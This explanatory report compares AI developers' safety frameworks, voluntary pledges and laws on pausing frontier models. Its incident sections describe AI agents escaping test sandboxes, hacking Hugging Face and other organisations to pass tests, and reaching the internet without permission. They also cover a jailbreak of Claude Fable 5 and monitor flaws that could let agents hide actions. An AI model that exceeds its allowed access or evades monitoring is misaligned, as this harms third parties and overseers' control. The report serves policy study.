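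The wording may soon change again. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in an earlier filing, the company said it was considering an update to keep people in charge of model development.

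Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made promises outside the policy. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". They include a 14-day cooling-off period after training, during which Anthropic will not use a new model to speed up further development, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require longer breaks of 60 to 90 days between generations of models.

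### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the four levels to two. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The levels now describe what a model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI judges separately whether its safeguards are sufficient. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability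 also needs them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework but kept tracking biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement.

The 2025 version also introduced an exit clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition sets a minimum, which Anthropic's 2024 clause did not, but the minimum could be very low if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

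Google DeepMind has been more tentative. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without mitigation. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take further measures such as more precise tests, so it had not strictly promised to stop.

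In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended security measures for each level and said its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. The September 2025 version of the framework added a level for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist human control. The company must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

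All three companies had therefore made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 text with the other two companies' 2025 texts.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | Critical levels for misuse, AI research and loss of human control |
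| Response | The company's planned safeguards and a Risk Report | Sufficient safeguards; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Stronger security and a safety case |
| What is gated | Development and deployment, but only in the two competitor situations | Release at High; development too at Critical | Release; also large-scale internal use at the levels for AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust as well | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | The company's own governance bodies |
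| Exit clause | The duty to delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, but must stay above the rival | No fixed clause; the February 2025 text makes adoption depend partly on other developers |

On paper, OpenAI now has the strictest rule of the three on development.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the closest AI developers have come to a common promise. The original 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They included companies from the United States, China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and France. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later.

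Each company promised to explain how it would keep the risks from its models below its thresholds for intolerable risk. If it could not keep them below those thresholds, it promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Unlike the three companies' own policies, the Seoul text contains no exception for cases where a rival goes ahead. But the companies choose the thresholds, so a signatory can keep its promise by setting them high, or describe them so vaguely that nobody can show it has crossed one.

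### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. First, the evidence about dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous, as with the biological tests of 2025, and by the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. RAND had described its own highest security level as "currently not possible".

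Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewrite, thinks the old promises did harm. He argues that standards nobody could meet in time drew effort away from achievable improvements, and that the prospect of a forced pause distorted the company's judgement of risk. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies, and regrets how strongly the first version suggested one.

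Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, bases his complaint on that impression. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz reproduces a discussion in which a critic objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence about pausing. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

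Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but should still answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and in a second article he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, says he never believed the promise.

The earlier texts support Habryka on the central point. Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in 2023 and "a public commitment not to train or deploy" in 2025. The exit clause made the promise conditional, but Anthropic amended the policy instead of invoking the clause. The introduction to version 3.4 says that a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace "has not yet arisen".

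Anthropic was entitled to amend the policy, and its board approved the change. But readers told in 2023 to expect mostly incremental amendments had little reason to expect Anthropic to remove the main commitment. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that much of the original text and many statements by staff made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, which he calls "pretty poor judgement". He also recalls staff discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. If so, Anthropic issued version 2.2, with its "public commitment", about four months after those discussions began.

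The timing of one change also raises doubts, because Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models seemed to be approaching it. Under the old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic required an "affirmative case" showing how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, so it had done some of the work the old threshold would have required.

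Yudkowsky's charge that the promise was empty is harder to defend in full. Anthropic says it developed better filters against dangerous requests to meet the ASL-3 standard, and it kept those safeguards in version 3.0. If the company's account is accurate, the policy was not empty, because it led Anthropic to build something. The charge fits the promise to pause better. Yudkowsky says AI companies renege on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due", and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to act on it.

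Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they value the new reports. Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that companies will cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own promises without publishing more in return. They also suggest unconditional promises that would have required Anthropic to give up fairly little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of capability. Anthropic therefore had options besides a promise to pause that it would not keep and goals that do not bind it.

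The Seoul pledge also still applies to Anthropic. Under version 3.4, the company could conclude that industry-wide AI risk is high, explain in a Risk Report why its own models add little to that risk, and go ahead with the approval of its board and the Trust. Whether that would break the pledge depends on where Anthropic sets its threshold for intolerable risk.

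## What did developers do when thresholds were reached?

When a model came close to a written threshold, developers mostly added safeguards and released it. They stopped training mainly after models had already escaped the computers meant to contain them. In every case the developer itself decided whether it had to act.

### The first threshold cases

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Its existing policy required them for any model that reached the weapons threshold, and also for any model that Anthropic could not yet show was far enough below it. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 actually needed them.

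Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company began preparing the protections while its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them. Anthropic could therefore launch Opus 4 with the protections in place, so the case does not show whether it would give up a release.

The safeguards included filters that check requests and answers in real time and block detailed help with weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Because the weights of a large model take up so much space, this limit would slow a thief down and make the theft easier to catch. Anthropic said the filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing and would sometimes block legitimate questions. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed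 that Opus 4 did not need them, but it still had ASL-3 safeguards in place when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High level in biology, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. The following month, it treated a model as High in biology for the first time, as a precaution. In February 2026, it took the same precaution for cyberattack with GPT-5.3-Codex.

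### GPT-6 Astra

The Critical level was a harder test because it restricts development as well as release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattack for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real-world systems, without human intervention.
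- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its judgement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, many Astra jobs were still on hold.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing attacks on known flaws, but might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and used two previously unreported flaws.

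OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its advanced cyber capabilities, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

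OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's own tests, which tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters had to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. By then it had new security requirements in place, so the rating did not lead to another general halt. In early August, the company had already acted on an unclear result, as Karnofsky recommends.

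### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own using software tools) escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

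OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the earlier activity was. After repairs, the company resumed the tests, and the agents found new ways out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

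No capability threshold required OpenAI to prevent the break-in. At the High level, the framework's safeguards apply to release, and the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had good monitoring software but did not run it on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

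After the discovery, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". It kept the largest planned run on hold until 28 August and some smaller experiments for longer.

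OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. According to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones. 刘 adds that investors were already disappointed with the company's growth. Its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second.

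Some online commentators suspected a marketing exercise, or thought that other developers might use "safety" to explain training runs that had gone badly. 刘 notes that outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, independently investigated the break-in, which makes it hard to dismiss the incident itself as publicity. Their investigation does not show how much the pause cost or whether two weeks was long enough.

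OpenAI had also taken a smaller step that summer. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. It used those failures to write new tests.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The August repairs did not solve the problem. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that condition.

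OpenAI's pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days. The company used teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that the agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

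By then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. METR and Redwood had also reported several weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

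On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jain did not specify the bar in the statement, and it could be either the framework's requirement for sufficient safeguards or a separate internal standard.

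OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use soon afterwards, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The article, which draws on reporting by Axios, also says that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models that were more capable but harder to control, and that staff thought some might never be released to the public. Withholding a model does not remove the risk from internal use, as the Hugging Face break-in had shown.

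### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had similar incidents. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, it disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had not promised these steps in advance because its policy had no threshold for cyberattack.

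Incidents at other developers have not always become public promptly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a hack by Meta's Muse during outside testing and three by Google's Gemini. The Gemini hacks happened in May, but Google disclosed them in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, from November to January. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on security is unsatisfactory. The company had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller internal research projects continued.

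Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays in internal and commercial launches costly, but said no safety incident had caused the training delay. Anthropic took this commercial risk only 11 days after listing its shares.

The same month, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated research threshold. Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to delay. Amodei presented the decision as a voluntary move to a higher safety standard. Anthropic did more than it had promised, unless one of the policy's two conditions about competitors applied.

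### Did thresholds or incidents cause the pauses?

| Case | Trigger written beforehand? | Main response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | ASL-3 safeguards at launch | Safeguards still in place in 2026 |
| OpenAI's High ratings, July 2025 and February 2026 | Yes | Safeguards before release | Cyber safeguards strengthened at later launches |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Partial pause, then restricted release | 27 days from warning to release |
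| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No | Pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| Break-ins by Claude, disclosed July 2026 | No | Some tests and training environments suspended | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's internet escape, September 2026 | No | Training of the most capable models paused | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | Release withheld | Successor released seven weeks later |
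| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No | Pretraining delayed | At least six weeks |

The clearest halts to training followed incidents that no written trigger covered. Astra is a partial exception, because the framework's Critical level led OpenAI to pause some work before anyone had misused the model. But OpenAI made that decision 18 days after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and might have been less cautious without that experience.

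OpenAI has not made clear which cause mattered more. On 18 August it gave both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. In September it wrote that it had put its commitment to slow or stop unsafe development "into action" after the incident. That commitment applies whenever the company finds a risk unacceptable, so it lacks a trigger defined in advance, which is what makes a conditional commitment useful.

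When developers don't pause at a threshold, that can be a good sign, since thresholds are meant to ensure that safeguards are ready before they are needed. This is a fair account of Claude Opus 4, but not of the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI had useful safeguards for its customers but did not apply them to its own tests. OpenAI's framework controlled release more tightly than internal use, and the harm came from internal use. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

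The evidence that outside pressure caused the pauses is weaker. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. But OpenAI attributed the decision to concerns its own researchers had raised. It also began restricting its models immediately after discovering the July break-in. Public attention may have affected how long the pauses lasted and how much the company disclosed, but the timing alone is not enough to show that.

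### The White House commitments

These cases come mostly from two companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments cover testing, information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change.

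The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

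Protection of model weights was the weakest area. The paper gives its average score as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The two averages differ only because Palantir, a data analysis company, is scored as meeting none of the three indicators in the lower one and all three in the higher one. The next weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

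A company can score low without having broken its commitments, because most of them did not require it to publish anything and it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are also uninformative. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84 percent.

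The wording of the promises also made them hard to score. For "protecting children", Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. They recommend more precise commitments and regular public reports, partly to show whether companies changed their behaviour. Their scores cannot show this, because a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway. The study also did not test how a company acts when a promise requires it to delay a valuable model.

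## How far has the law turned these promises into duties?

The European Union and California legally require the largest AI developers to set out a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027. None of these laws sets a level of danger at which every developer must stop. The European Commission can have a dangerous model taken off the market. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, not an AI law, to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

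A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework only lets other people read it. If the law requires them to follow the framework, breaking a promise in it is an offence, but developers still choose what to promise. A legal duty to stop applies even to developers that never promised to stop.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI and regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

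The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, has developers set that limit themselves. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

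Under that chapter, a developer must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. For example, one tier might cover models that can explain published biology, and the next might cover models that can guide a novice through making a weapon. The developer then sets rules, called acceptance criteria, for deciding whether the risk at a given tier is tolerable, and includes a safety margin. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

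A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or expects that it soon won't, it must act before proceeding. It can withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, and it must then assess the risks again. This conditional commitment covers development as well as release, so it is broader than Anthropic's current promise to delay. However, the developer still chooses the risk tiers and judges whether the risks are acceptable. The main check is that it must send its framework and a report on each model to the Commission, and must normally bring in independent evaluators.

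Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require new safeguards if the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is formally a request, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

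These powers are weakest before a company releases a model. The Act mainly concerns models on the EU market, and its recitals exclude some models that a company uses only for internal processes. For example, an order to withdraw a model from sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in mainly involved an internal model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing its capability thresholds and safeguards, and must "implement" and "comply with" it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

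California's law requires a developer to halt at a certain threshold only if the developer's own framework says it will. A developer may also change its framework, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, which it did eight weeks after the law took effect.

The California law may not have covered that promise, because Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He worries that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice. But the law forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the attorney general might still have a case against a company whose better-known policy misled people.

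The reporting rules have gaps too. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which helps with the problem the EU law leaves open. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would probably have depended on the deception condition.

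The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a comparable ban in 2024. Both states instead passed laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

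Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as "transparency legislation". Anthropic supported these laws because it was still unclear what form the risks would take, but Amodei now thinks transparency is not enough.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
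|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Size limit for the main duties | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Publish a framework | Send it to the Commission; publish a summary where needed | Yes | Yes |
| Follow it | Yes, for signatories of the Code | Yes | Yes |
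| Stop | Signatories, if they find the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also have a model withdrawn | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| Largest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of that revenue. If a halt would cost the company hundreds of millions, the fine alone gives it little reason to comply, and enforcement has to depend on embarrassment, whistleblowers and the threat of further lawsuits.

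California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed an incentive to follow safety standards rather than a duty to stop. Private bodies approved by the state would set the standards and certify developers that met them, and a certified developer would gain some protection if an injured person sued. A developer without a certificate could still sell its model.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can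 enforce it in court. An auditor could report that a company's controls had failed, but could not make the company stop.

Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think voluntary promises are enough. He argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its promises, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

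Three months before the accord, the government had shown that it could block access to a model without an AI law. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models it had just launched, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department, and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. TechCentral, a South African news site, attributes the decision to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

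The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

The government was worried about a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified software vulnerabilities and in one case written code to exploit them. According to Anthropic, the researchers had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Aydoğan Ağlarcı reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) that the company called the problem minor and said other public models could do the same. Anthropic also said it had spent thousands of hours testing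 the safeguards with the US government and others before release. Most of what is publicly known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small.

The precise legal basis is also unclear. Anthropic said only that the order cited "national security authorities" and that the letter did not explain the concern in detail. The government does not appear to have stated a condition in advance. Anthropic said the talks on restoring access had followed no rules or protocol. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

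The suspension was a real halt, but it had no published trigger, so other developers couldn't tell what they had to avoid. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, warned that the government could now use such an order against any company "that becomes inconvenient". A written threshold would have made it easier for developers to predict a halt and harder for the government to abuse its power to order one.

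### Who should be able to block a model?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models before release. He based the idea on Finra, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government oversight. AI developers would fund the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology.

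Under the plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all gave the plan some support.

Under this plan, Anthropic would have known which tests Fable 5 had to pass. But TechCentral points out that the government would have kept its export powers and could still have suspended the model. The plan also doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to the voluntary stage. He says international standards bodies in finance worked because there were real penalties for ignoring them.

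Amodei wants a statute to give the government power to block models. His June essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which cannot fly passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified them. Either a government agency or private organisations it licensed would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse a release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would need protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

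### The appeals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei extended this plan from the release of models to their training and internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block any of the three if a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This would be a conditional commitment with the force of law. However, Amodei proposed no threshold values. Congress would choose a qualified agency to set them.

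The law would also require his 60- to 90-day break between generations of models. If a company finished training a much more capable model on 1 March, it could not use that model to help build the next one until 30 April at the earliest. It could use the new model for safety work in the meantime, and the agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own trial of a 14-day wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model. The rule would slow development without halting it, because staff could keep working with the previous model.

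OpenAI published its own appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI wants industry-wide standards so that a company that takes longer over safety does not lose out to faster rivals. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

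AI companies already control their own research and release schedules, as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed in September, so a sceptic might ask why they don't just slow down. Anthropic has since delayed a model, which partly answers the charge that companies asking for regulation are hypocrites. But that delay doesn't make the law unnecessary, because it does nothing to slow a careless rival. For this reason, Amodei says the only way to get every company to comply is to "mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

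### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He argues that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that businesses making many small custom models cannot. Vice President JD Vance had said in September that the companies' requests for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

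VandeHei and Allen reply briefly that safety advocates have long warned about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. But this makes Sacks's point about costs more pressing, since a law that covered small models would burden the businesses he wants to protect. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, but that would not address the risk from small models.

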